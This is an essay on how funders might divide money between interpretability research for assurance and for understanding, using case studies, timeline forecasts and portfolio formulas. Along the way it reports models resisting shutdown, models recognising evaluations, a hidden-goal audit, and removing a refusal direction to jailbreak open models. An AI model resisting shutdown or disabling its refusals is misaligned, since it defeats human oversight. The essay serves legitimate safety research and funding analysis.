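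White-box methods would have been expensive on such a large model, so the researchers started by examining its reasoning. The model couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, which supports their explanation that it was confused about which took priority.

The procedure gives internals no credit here, but it gives some to the team's scientific training, which helped the team think of a rival explanation and a way to test it. Compliance alone does not prove that the model had been confused, because a model that wanted to survive might also give way to a firmer instruction. Removing the conflict another way, such as by letting the model finish before the shutdown, would have separated the explanations better. Palisade, another research group, also found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. Google DeepMind's team could not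 investigate because it had no access to those models.

Reading a model's reasoning works when the model explains itself honestly. In *Pando* (2026), a benchmark in which researchers control whether a model's explanations are faithful, misleading or absent, prompting did at least as well as every white-box method when the explanations were faithful. The explanations in the shutdown study were probably faithful too, so it provides little evidence about a model that hides its reasons.

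### Better models and new discoveries

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Christopher Potts says he thinks interpretability has already improved models. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a network was using, and used it to design one of the best image classifiers of the time. Potts also cites induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever came after it. Their discovery helped researchers design better state space models, which process long texts with less computation than ordinary transformers. Register tokens, extra positions where an image model can store information, came from studying odd activations in existing models.

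These are returns on understanding, but Potts also counts as interpretability any close analysis of how networks behave, including informal trial and error. By that definition, nearly every advance in AI owes something to interpretability. A funder estimating what a grant for mechanistic work might return should count only cases like induction heads, where designers relied on a stated finding about a mechanism.

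Potts was less impressed by the benefits for safety. His example is the update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it through training and instructions, without analysing any circuit or feature. He wrote that he still had no success story. The later Sonnet 4.5 results partly meet his standard, since white-box methods helped Anthropic interpret its own tests. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on adversarial behavioural testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

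Researchers have also used model internals to learn about the world. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted directions from the activations of AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, and kept those that represented ideas rarely found in human games. Four grandmasters studied positions that illustrated the ideas and then did better on new ones. The group was small, and grandmasters also learn by studying the program's games, so the benefit of using activations is uncertain. In biology, Elana Simon and James Zou's *InterPLM* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to a model trained on protein sequences. The features matched many more known biological concepts than single neurons did, and some pointed to labels missing from protein databases. The comparison with neurons lets readers see what the autoencoders added. A funder whose goal is scientific understanding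 can count both results in full, although neither makes a language model safer.

### When a benefit is also a cost

One possible downside of these benefits is faster AI development, which may leave less time for safety research. Some findings also help people defeat safeguards. Members of Google DeepMind's team had earlier shown that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Removing that direction confirms the explanation but also jailbreaks the model, and anyone with the weights of an open model can do it.

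This has led to a dispute about publication. People who would hold some results back argue that a clear account of how networks work suggests improvements straight away, whereas its safety benefits may take years. Companies building the most capable systems have the staff and computing power to exploit a result first, and nobody can withdraw it once it is public.

Those who favour publication reply that interpretability has contributed little to AI progress compared with more data and computing power, and that laboratories will analyse their own models anyway. Secrecy would then mostly slow universities, small safety groups and the outsiders who check a company's claims. Publishing an attack also lets developers learn about it before they release a model's weights.

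Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan conclude in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023) that no single rule fits every result. They recommend publishing work that has little potential to advance capabilities, and showing riskier work to a few trusted people first. That seems sensible for a foundation too, if it agrees the terms with researchers before the project starts. A finding that makes training much cheaper needs this kind of review, but a study of how one model represents deception rarely does. The foundation should also measure harm against what would have happened without its grant. If a laboratory would have found the same improvement three months later, the harm is three months of acceleration.

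### What the cases support

| Case | Return on understanding | Contribution to assurance | Would a simpler method have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Moderate: older work on directions found a new use | A warning that a test score was too favourable | Partly: transcripts revealed the problem, and prompts might have measured it |
| Hidden-goal audit | Some, through sparse autoencoders | Auditors with full access can find one planted goal | Possibly: searching the training data accounted for some successes |
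| Claude Mythos Preview | Good: emotion vectors led to an unexpected explanation | Flagged training problems and a better-controlled test of recognition | Probably for some flagged episodes, less likely for the emotion finding |
| Shutdown study | None from internals | A benign explanation for one model's behaviour | Yes |
| Potts's model improvements | Good where designers used a stated mechanism | None directly, and a possible cost | Varies |
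| Chess and proteins | Good, though the chess study was small | None | Unclear for chess; single neurons did worse for proteins |

The table makes the typical return look too high, since most of these cases are known because something worked. If Anthropic had tried white-box methods on ten questions about a model and published only the two that gave interesting answers, the table would look the same as if Anthropic had tried only two. Potts chose his examples to answer sceptics, so they don't show how many mechanistic findings never improved a model.

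Selection can also work in the other direction. The shutdown study comes from an essay recommending simple methods, so its authors had good reason to choose a case where one worked. *AuditBench* is less exposed to either bias because it includes tools that failed or did harm. A funder could get a better estimate by asking a laboratory to list every safety assessment from one year, the white-box methods it tried in each, and any decision that changed as a result.

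## Comparing portfolios when the date of payoff is unknown

A funder who has estimated what assurance and understanding might each return still has to compare results that would arrive at different times. A theory of how models represent goals might be worth far more than a monitor, but it does nothing for the safety of systems that developers release before it is finished. A short formula makes the comparison explicit. Nobody knows the right numbers to put into it, so it can't settle the choice, but it can show which disagreements change the answer.

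### A formula for one project

Write *p* for the chance that a project succeeds, *v* for the value of its result and *d* for its payoff delay in years. Let *S*(*d*) be the probability that the deadline falls later than *d*. Then

expected value = *p* × *v* × *S*(*d*)

Two hypothetical projects cost the same. An assurance project, such as a better monitor for deception, has a 50% chance of success, a value of 1 and a delay of 2 years. An understanding project, such as a theory of how training gives models their goals, has a 15% chance of success, a value of 10 and a delay of 6 years.

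| | Longer timeline | Shorter timeline |
|---|---|---|
| *S*(2) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| *S*(6) | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| Assurance: 0.5 × 1 × *S*(2) | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Understanding: 0.15 × 10 × *S*(6) | 0.525 | 0.15 |

The ranking reverses between the columns, although the projects are the same. Understanding ranks higher when 1.5 × *S*(6) is greater than 0.5 × *S*(2), which means *S*(6)/*S*(2) is greater than one third. That ratio is the chance that a deadline that has not arrived after two years will not arrive in the next four. It is 50 per cent on the longer timeline and 20 per cent on the shorter one. Two funders who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on the better project if they both put this chance above one third or both put it below.

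A funder who can't choose between the timelines should average each portfolio's scores across them. With equal weights, assurance averages 0.30 and understanding about 0.34. Understanding scores 0.175 higher than assurance if the longer timeline is right and 0.10 lower if it is wrong, so it has the higher average when the longer timeline gets a weight of more than about 36 per cent. A funder who planned only for the more likely timeline would still choose assurance at weights between about 36 and 50 per cent.

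The delay has to include the time needed to make the result usable. If the theory took six years and developers needed two more to build a tool from it, the relevant figure would be *S*(8). If *S*(8) is 0.25 on the longer timeline, the score for understanding falls from 0.525 to 0.375, barely ahead of assurance.

### How long each kind of work might take

Barez and colleagues leave the division of resources as an open challenge, but they rate six kinds of interpretability research by expected time to impact.

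| Programme | Aim | Time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Safety fixes without complete understanding | Short | High | Medium |
| Automated | AI pipelines that find and explain features and circuits | Short | Medium | Low |
| Across time | Predicting and controlling later behaviour from how training unfolds | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
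| Developmental | How representations and abilities form in training | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Ambitious | A complete causal account | Long | Low | High |

The only programme with a high rating for robustness to deception is also one of the slowest. This is an argument for giving ambitious work a larger *v*, because a funder most needs a tool to work when a model is deceptive, and a tool that such a model can fool is worth least then. However, the rating assumes that the programme succeeds, and so far its results come mainly from small, controlled settings.

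These expert judgements are in words, so a funder has to convert them into years. Anthropic's interpretability team uses a horizon of 6 to 18 months for its practical work, so two years is a cautious reading of "short". Six years may be too optimistic for "long", since directed research took about nine years to reach a weapon in the Hindsight study. A funder who prefers nine years would score the understanding project with *S*(9), which would be close to zero on the shorter timeline.

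### Dividing a budget

The funder would put the whole budget into the project with the higher score if every extra dollar were as useful as the last, but returns usually diminish. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it should grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent. Going from $1 million to $10 million then adds about as much to the chance of success as going from $10 million to $100 million, and the value of one more dollar is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total already spent.

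Let *a* and *b* be the scores of the assurance and understanding projects, *B* the budget, and *x* the part that goes to assurance. The best split makes the last dollar equally useful on both sides:

*a*/*x* = *b*/(*B* − *x*), so *x*/*B* = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

Assurance gets 40 per cent of the money (0.35/0.875) on the longer timeline and 62.5 per cent (0.25/0.40) on the shorter one. Switching timelines reverses the ranking but moves less than a quarter of the money.

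The split doesn't depend much on the logarithm. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) assumes that research grows with spending raised to the power 0.3, so doubling spending multiplies growth by about 1.23. If the returns on both projects followed that rule, assurance would get 36 per cent on the longer timeline and 67 per cent on the shorter one.

A small funder may still do better to concentrate its money. Cook and Corlouer model the chance of success as an S-shaped function of preparation, so the first efforts achieve little and later ones much more. In their calculations, a funder with little money does best to save until it can reach the steep part of the curve. A foundation with enough money for only one capable team shouldn't divide that money between two teams that are too small, even if a formula recommends a 40:60 split.

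#### What other funders are paying for

In Cotton-Barratt's argument, *x* includes everyone's spending. Suppose a foundation has 10 units to give away, while laboratories and other funders already spend 20 on assurance and 5 on understanding. On the longer timeline, the best division of all 35 units puts 14 into assurance. Others already spend more than that, so the foundation should give its whole budget to understanding. On the shorter timeline, the best division puts about 21.9 units into assurance, so the foundation should give 1.9 to assurance and the remaining 8.1 to understanding. What others spend can matter more than the date of the deadline, and laboratories could publish their own spending now.

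#### Why early deadlines deserve extra weight

Cotton-Barratt's main argument favours assurance. If the deadline comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each person's work matters more. If it comes late, many others will have joined in, and the world will probably be richer.

The simple formula ignores the fact that each project counts for less when the field does more work. On the longer timeline, there is a 0.35 chance that the deadline falls between two and six years away and a 0.35 chance that it falls later. If the field does three times as much work in the later case, any one project counts for a third as much in that case. Assurance then scores 0.5 × (0.35 + 0.35/3), or about 0.23. Understanding, which helps only in the later case, scores 1.5 × 0.35/3, or about 0.18. Assurance now scores higher on this timeline, whereas it scored lower under the simple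 formula. The two score equally when the field does exactly twice as much work in the later case.

Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that, using guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median guesses were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work would be 1.5 times as well suited to it, and that late arrival would attract 10 times as much work in total. Multiplied together, these guesses make work aimed at early arrival about 3.3 times as valuable.

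In a second calculation, Cotton-Barratt assumed that present work attracts more work later, in proportion to what already exists. The median guess was that three times as much work had already gone into late arrival as into early arrival, so the same extra effort would increase the early total by three times the percentage. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at late arrival was still about one and a half times as valuable, because late arrival was much more likely. Cotton-Barratt expected the true value to fall between the two results. For interpretability, the second calculation favours projects aimed at scientific understanding that train people or start a line of research others will continue. It gives little support to a one-off study of a single network.

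### What current forecasts imply about the deadline

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development substantially. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

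Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Several simple extrapolations then put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

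If the deadline is the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts, these forecasts put the chance that it falls after the end of 2027 at 35 to 65 per cent. *S*(2) must be lower, so the "shorter timeline" above, with *S*(2) at 0.5, may be too long for someone who accepts these forecasts. If the deadline is when a company hands its AI research over to AI, even a two-year assurance project will probably finish too late. The funder should then look for work that produces results within months, or for ways to delay the deadline. Lifland and colleagues call for pausing or substantially slowing frontier development.

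A slowdown would raise both scores but might not change which is higher. Suppose *S*(4) is 0.25 on the shorter timeline, and an agreement rules out dangerous systems for two years and shifts the rest of the curve two years later. *S*(2) becomes 1 and *S*(6) becomes 0.25. The score for assurance rises to 0.5 and the score for understanding to 0.375. Assurance still scores higher, but its share of a divided budget falls from 62.5 to 57 per cent.

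#### Reasons to expect a slower change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will determine how quickly it affects society. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

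Kapoor and colleagues give no dates, so their essay doesn't provide a value for *S*. Their argument matters most where the danger depends on adoption. A hospital or a bank may take years to hand important work to an AI agent, which gives researchers more time to produce evidence about that use. But slow adoption elsewhere doesn't delay a developer that uses a new model for its own research the week it finishes training. A funder should therefore set a separate deadline for each kind of system it wants to make safe.

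Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's report but disputes what follows from it. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, but people with longer timelines mostly doubt a later step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything. That step may need data from other fields, which takes time to collect. Tadepalli's objection matters much more for a deadline based on broad superhuman ability than for one based on automated AI research.

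#### How far the forecasts have moved

*Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 27 per cent chance of AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2028, with a median of 2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines hadn't changed much, but in November Kokotajlo's group gave 35 to 65 per cent for a similar milestone before 2028.

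The group has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the group's *AI 2027* scenario, a figure later revised to about 75 per cent. But in August 2026 even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of results and found that most other forecasters had also underestimated progress.

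Ord concludes that people should spread their expectations over many years. Ord's median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years and about a one in five chance within five years. From December 2026, this implies very roughly an *S*(2) of 0.9 and an *S*(6) of 0.75, which give values of 0.45 for assurance and 1.13 for understanding. Ord made this forecast before METR's report, but a funder's forecast would now have to differ greatly from Ord's for assurance to have the higher value.

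At the other extreme, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Informed people's forecasts now differ so widely that the choice of forecaster can determine the portfolio. Averaging several forecasts is safer than relying on one. A funder should also expect the average to change during any grant it makes, which is a good reason not to commit the whole budget in one year.

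### When AI speeds up the research

The same AI progress that brings the deadline closer could also shorten the payoff delay. Suppose AI researchers cut the understanding project from six years to four. On the shorter timeline, with *S*(4) at 0.25, the project's score rises from 0.15 to 0.375, overtaking assurance, which scores 0.25. The best split again gives assurance 40 per cent of the budget.

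AI would probably speed up the assurance project too. Cutting its delay by the same third, to 16 months, would raise its score to about 0.32, assuming a 0.63 chance that the deadline comes later than that. The understanding project would still score higher, because its long delay had caused most of its loss in score.

The calculation assumes that the deadline does not move. If AI sped up interpretability and AI development by the same factor, everything that would have happened within six years would happen within four, including the deadline. *S*(4) would then be 0.1, the old value of *S*(6), and understanding would still score 0.15. The project gains only if AI speeds up interpretability more than it speeds up development of the systems that interpretability is meant to make safe. Lifland and colleagues estimate a speedup of 1.7, which would shorten six years to about three and a half,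 but their figure is for AI progress as a whole, so it is not evidence that interpretability would speed up more.

Part of the delay may also be hard to shorten. If a third of the six years is spent on human judgement that AI can't replace, AI has to double the speed of the remaining work to bring the total down to four years. If the human share is half, AI has to triple that speed.

#### Which parts AI can take over

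Barez and colleagues describe a common pipeline for automated interpretability. For each feature that a sparse autoencoder finds, an AI agent reads texts that strongly activate the feature and guesses what it represents. A second agent uses that guess to predict the feature's activity on new texts, and the guess passes if the predictions match the actual activity.

A single language model that writes all the explanations could misdescribe a whole class of features in the same way, whereas a human team's errors are at least partly independent. The model might also report mainly positive results, or produce the explanations researchers seem to want. If developers use its explanations to improve the model that writes the next ones, the scores can rise without any improvement in understanding.

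Barez and colleagues suggest, as one safeguard, that people check a random sample of explanations, for example 5 per cent. For a million features, that would be 50,000 explanations. At five minutes each, checking them would take one person about two years of full-time work. Funding for this checking becomes more valuable as explanations become cheaper to produce.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the gap between checkable and open-ended work, AI will speed up some understanding projects much more than others. ARC requires an explanation to yield a good estimate of a network's accuracy, so a computer can score an AI agent's attempts, but a task like "explain how this model represents goals" has no such score. In Wiblin's account of an August 2026 interview, Ord similarly distinguishes progress by small, measurable improvements, which current models may manage, from progress that depends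 on rare creative ideas, which they haven't yet shown they can produce. Applicants who expect AI to shorten their project should say which steps it will do and who will check them.

### Funding the work now or leaving it for later

A funder might wait if AI researchers will soon do the understanding project cheaply. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that they would produce the same result in time without the grant. The grant then adds only 40 per cent of 0.375, or 0.15, and assurance is again the better choice. Understanding remains better only if the chance of somebody else producing its result in time is below one third, assuming nobody else would produce the assurance result.

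*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) gives several reasons to delay specific research. People see distant problems poorly, so they may work on the wrong one. Others may solve the problem anyway, and better tools may make the same work easier. Ord thought it plausible that specific research could have less than a tenth of the value if done early rather than later.

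Other work loses value if it waits. Correcting a field's direction, improving skills, and bringing in people who will recruit others all do more good the sooner they happen. Ord thought such work could be worth ten times as much when done early. Some research also has to happen in sequence because each result builds on the last, so adding people at the end doesn't make up for a late start. Ord was less sure of this effect, since examples from business seemed to involve a couple of years at most.

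Ord recommended leaving most specific research to later decades, at a time when a survey of experts put a 50 per cent chance on roughly human-level AI by 2040. That advice doesn't fit a deadline that may be two years away, but the reasons for it still help to decide which interpretability projects to fund first. Labelling the features of one current model can wait, because the model will become obsolete and a later AI system could do the work in an afternoon. Funders should pay now for collections of models with planted faults, access to activations for outside researchers, and training for people to judge explanations. Later AI researchers will need all of these, and an AI system can't be the only judge of its own explanations.

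#### Keeping money for the last moment

Cook and Corlouer calculated how fast a funder should spend to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. They include the possibility of a "fire alarm", a period when everyone knows AGI is close and the funder can spend some of its remaining money. In one version, the funder spends 10 per cent of its money in the last six months, and the result is 36 per cent better on their measure than with no alarm. Spending 20 per cent over a full year gives a 56 per cent better result. They also suggest modelling help from capable AI by raising the returns to research in that period.

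The alarm made it best to spend faster beforehand as well, so these results don't support hoarding. Cook and Corlouer recommend spending about 35 per cent of the fund a year if the median arrival date is 2030 and the safety problem is hard, and closer to 5 per cent if the median is 2050. They split the spending about equally between research and influence over AI developers, so their results don't show how to divide research between understanding and assurance. The results do suggest that an interpretability funder who believes in short timelines should spend quickly and keep a modest reserve for AI researchers and the people who will check them. The reserve is useless unless the funder has already decided what would count as the alarm and what the reserve would buy.

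Results also lose value before they are used, and the formula ignores this. If a monitor is ready in two years and the deadline comes in ten, it has to stay useful for eight years. Cook guessed that research depreciates by about 3 per cent a year, but 20 per cent was within the range he found plausible. Over eight years, the monitor would keep about 79 per cent of its value at the lower rate and 20 per cent at the higher one. A probe trained on one model's activations may be nearer the higher rate, while a general finding about how networks learn may be nearer the lower one. On a long timeline, this difference further favours research for understanding.

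### Paying for research in stages

So far the funder has had to decide on the whole project at the start. Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) studies a searcher who can pay to find out what each option is worth before choosing one. In one example, a company has two possible technologies for making the same product and will use at most one.

Weitzman gives each option a reservation price. This is the value *z* of a guaranteed alternative that would make it just worth paying the cost *c* to look:

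*c* = expected value of max(*x* − *z*, 0)

where *x* is the unknown reward. The searcher looks first at the option with the highest *z*, and stops once the best reward found so far is higher than the *z* of every option left.

The rule often favours long shots. *Pandoras box* applies it to a student who can pay 0.25 to visit a school and learn how much it is worth to them. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, averaging 2.5. School C has a 5 per cent chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth 1.5 or nothing, averaging about 0.9. School C still has the higher reservation price, 5 compared with 4 for School A, so the student should visit it first. If School C turns out to be worth little, the student has lost only the price of the visit and can still choose another school.

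The same logic applies to the understanding project, even on the shorter timeline. If learning how each project would turn out cost 0.05, in the units used for value, understanding would have a reservation price of about 6.7 and assurance one of 0.8. Under Weitzman's rule, a funder would start with understanding, although its average value is lower. But the rule assumes that the other option will still be available afterwards, and a funder who waited six years for the answer might never get to try the assurance project. Above all, then, a funder needs a cheap early test. The rule also assumes that the options are independent and that only the best one counts, so it suits rival methods for a single problem better than a choice between a theory and a monitor.

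#### What a first stage is worth

Suppose the understanding project costs 10 units, and the first unit is enough to show whether the approach is promising. There is a 0.3 chance that it is, and a promising approach has a 0.5 chance of success. An unpromising one always fails. The overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the same as before, but the funder pays the remaining 9 units only if the first stage goes well:

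expected cost = 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7 units

On the shorter timeline, staging cuts the understanding project's cost from 10 units to 3.7, while its score stays at 0.15. Its score per unit of money rises from 0.015 to about 0.041. An assurance project that costs 10 units and scores 0.25 returns 0.025 per unit, so staging ranks the understanding project higher even though the deadline is the same.

Assurance work can also be funded in stages. If the first unit of spending had a 0.6 chance of showing promise, and a promising project had a five-in-six chance of success, the expected cost would be 6.4 units and the score per unit about 0.039, almost the same as for understanding. Staging helps understanding more because more of its projects fail, so an early test saves more money.

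Real tests make mistakes, so suppose the first stage rejects 20 per cent of promising approaches and passes 10 per cent of the others. The chance of success falls to 0.12 and the expected cost rises slightly, to about 3.8 units. The project then returns about 0.032 per unit on the shorter timeline, well above the 0.015 of an unstaged grant, but it loses a fifth of the eventual successes. That is a serious loss for a programme whose value lies in a few great discoveries, and the approaches that look least promising after a tenth of the money has been spent may include the most original.

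A first stage has to be long enough to produce useful evidence. A team can test within months whether a method finds planted faults, but may need years to find out whether a theory of learning is right. Good researchers may also refuse a job that has a 70 per cent chance of ending after the first stage. A funder can reduce this problem by guaranteeing salaries for longer than the project itself, though this raises the expected cost.

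### Projects that fail together

Adding up projects' scores assumes that each project's value doesn't depend on the others. Two methods that solve the same problem are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, while a theory that makes a monitor trustworthy may be worth more with the monitor than without it.

Shared failure is easier to overlook. Suppose a funder supports two methods for detecting hidden goals, each with a 0.5 chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 0.75. Now suppose that both depend on the assumption that models represent goals as directions in their activations. The assumption has a 0.625 chance of being true, and each method works with a chance of 0.8 if it is. Each method still has a 0.5 chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only 0.6:

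0.625 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.6

The second method adds 0.10 instead of 0.25, and more methods of the same kind could never raise the total chance of success above 0.625. An independent method with only a 0.3 chance of success would add 0.15, so it is the better second grant, even though a reviewer ranking the proposals individually would put it last. This is a realistic concern for an interpretability portfolio because probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all treat concepts as directions. The funder can ask each applicant which assumption, if false, would make the project fail, then count how many grants depend on the same one.

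Projects can also fail together because the deadline comes before any of them finish. Ten independent projects aimed at scientific understanding, each with a 0.15 chance of success, have about an 80 per cent chance of at least one success. But if they all take six years, and the probability *S*(6) that the deadline has not come by then is 0.1, the chance of a success in time is about 8 per cent. Adding more six-year projects can't raise that above 10 per cent. A funder who wants to be reasonably sure of a useful result by the deadline has to include shorter projects, even if longer ones have a higher expected value.

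### Working with invented inputs

The numbers given for the two projects are invented, and a real funder's would be guesses. Cook and Corlouer's calculation has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook reports spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more" when choosing the default values. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues disagreed so much that work on early arrival is about a tenth as valuable as work on late arrival using the lowest guess for every input, and about 150 times as valuable using the highest.

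The value of understanding, *v*, is the hardest input to estimate, so it helps to calculate where the ranking changes. With the other inputs fixed, understanding beats assurance if *v* is more than about 6.7 on the longer timeline, or about 16.7 on the shorter one. A committee split between 10 and 15 doesn't need to agree, because both values give the same ranking on each timeline. If half its members think *v* is 5 and the other half think it is 50, the formula can't help them until they find out why they disagree.

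Members should write down their guesses before discussing them. Otherwise the first confident speaker may sway everyone else's guesses, and the committee will mistake the result for agreement. Members should also apply the same standard to both kinds of work, rather than multiplying an understanding project's value by ten because it might change the field while scoring a monitor only on the model it was built for.

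A funder can also use the formula to estimate how much to spend on a better forecast of the timeline. A funder that gives the two timelines equal weight and can fund only one project should choose understanding, which has an average score of about 0.34. If it could first learn which timeline was right, it would choose understanding on the longer one and assurance on the shorter, raising the average to about 0.39, an improvement of about 15 per cent. No forecast is perfect, so a better one is worth less than 15 per cent of the budget. Staging nearly tripled the return on each unit spent on understanding, and the funder can arrange it without knowing the deadline.

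## Setting measures of progress and rules for stopping

Paying for research in stages saves money only if the early results separate promising projects from hopeless ones. A funder can judge those results by internal measures and by proxy tasks. Internal measures assess the explanation itself, such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations. Proxy tasks test what people can do with the explanation, such as predicting a model's behaviour or finding a fault that another team planted. A project can do well on one and badly on the other, as researchers found with sparse autoencoders.

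### What the measures can show

Reconstruction error measures how much an explanation loses when it stands in for the real activations. Researchers often report it as explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

A perfect copy scores 1, and a method that always guesses the average activation scores 0.

Feature quality depends on whether people can say what a feature represents. Gao describes a demanding test of this in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers describe when they think a feature activates, simulate its activity from that description, and replace the real values in the model with the simulated ones. If the description is right, the model should work as well as before.

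Circuit faithfulness is about whether a proposed circuit really does the work. Barez and colleagues recommend checking this in two ways. If *M* is the model's score on a task, then

necessity = 1 − *M*(circuit disabled) / *M*(whole model)

sufficiency = *M*(everything except the circuit disabled) / *M*(whole model)

Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of cases right, but only 9 per cent with the circuit disabled and 72 per cent with everything else disabled. The circuit's necessity is 0.9 and its sufficiency is 0.8. Barez and colleagues advise running the same tests on random sets of components as large as the circuit, since removing almost any large part of a network may ruin its performance.

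Internal measures show how much of a network remains unexplained, and researchers can use them without having a specific safety problem to solve. They don't show whether the unexplained part matters. A proxy task can show that a method is useful, but its results are hard to generalise. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who tested sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, found it unexpectedly difficult to decide how much one result should change their minds. A method might succeed because the case was unusually easy, or fail because the task didn't suit it.

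In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team judges a proxy task by whether success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to their real goal. The team rejects lower reconstruction error as a proxy task because they can't see which safety goal it would advance.

### What happened to sparse autoencoders

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) recount the early successes of autoencoders in *Position*. In 2023 researchers trained autoencoders on small language models and found features for concepts such as Arabic text and citations in scientific papers. Anthropic later found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a much larger model and used it to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every answer. Google DeepMind's team hoped that autoencoders would eventually translate any activation into readable concepts, which would have made most other interpretability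 work easier. Some researchers also hoped that the features would be the model's own true set of concepts.

Researchers compared designs by their error at a given number of active features. Newer designs kept reducing this error, but the scores never showed how small it had to be for the features to be useful.

#### High scores with the wrong features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a good reconstruction means an autoencoder has found the right features. Nobody knows the right features in a real model, so they made artificial activations from 3,200 known ones, with about 20 active at a time. As in real models, some features were much more common than others. They trained four autoencoder designs and gave each the correct number of features.

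All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. They found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. This is a serious weakness for safety work because a feature that is active only when a model considers sabotage would presumably be rare.

Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed an important part at random values or kept it close to those values.

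| Measure | Partly random versions | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison shows that a funder can't take high scores on these four measures as evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's real concepts. It doesn't show that trained features are meaningless, because the partly random versions still learned something. The last two rows are also a reason for caution about proxy tasks, since they measure what researchers can do with the features and the scores still barely differ between the two groups.

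#### Probing, steering and unlearning

Smith and colleagues had expected autoencoders to help detect harmful requests in unfamiliar situations. An ordinary probe uses all the activations, so it might rely on accidental patterns in its training examples. They thought a probe that used only a few readable features would rely on the important concepts instead.

They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested them on other datasets with jailbreaks they had held back. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters. The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Probes that used a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. Probes with around 20 features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite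 of the prediction. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap.

The ordinary probe made almost no mistakes in this test, which left autoencoders almost no room to do better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test with 113 classification tasks. They included difficult conditions, such as few training examples and wrong labels, in which a method that finds real concepts ought to have an advantage. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the autoencoders did not consistently beat the baselines in these conditions either, and suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on useful tasks.

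According to Peng and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning were better than autoencoder features at getting a model to write about a chosen concept. Farrell and colleagues had poor results when they used features to make a model forget knowledge related to biosecurity.

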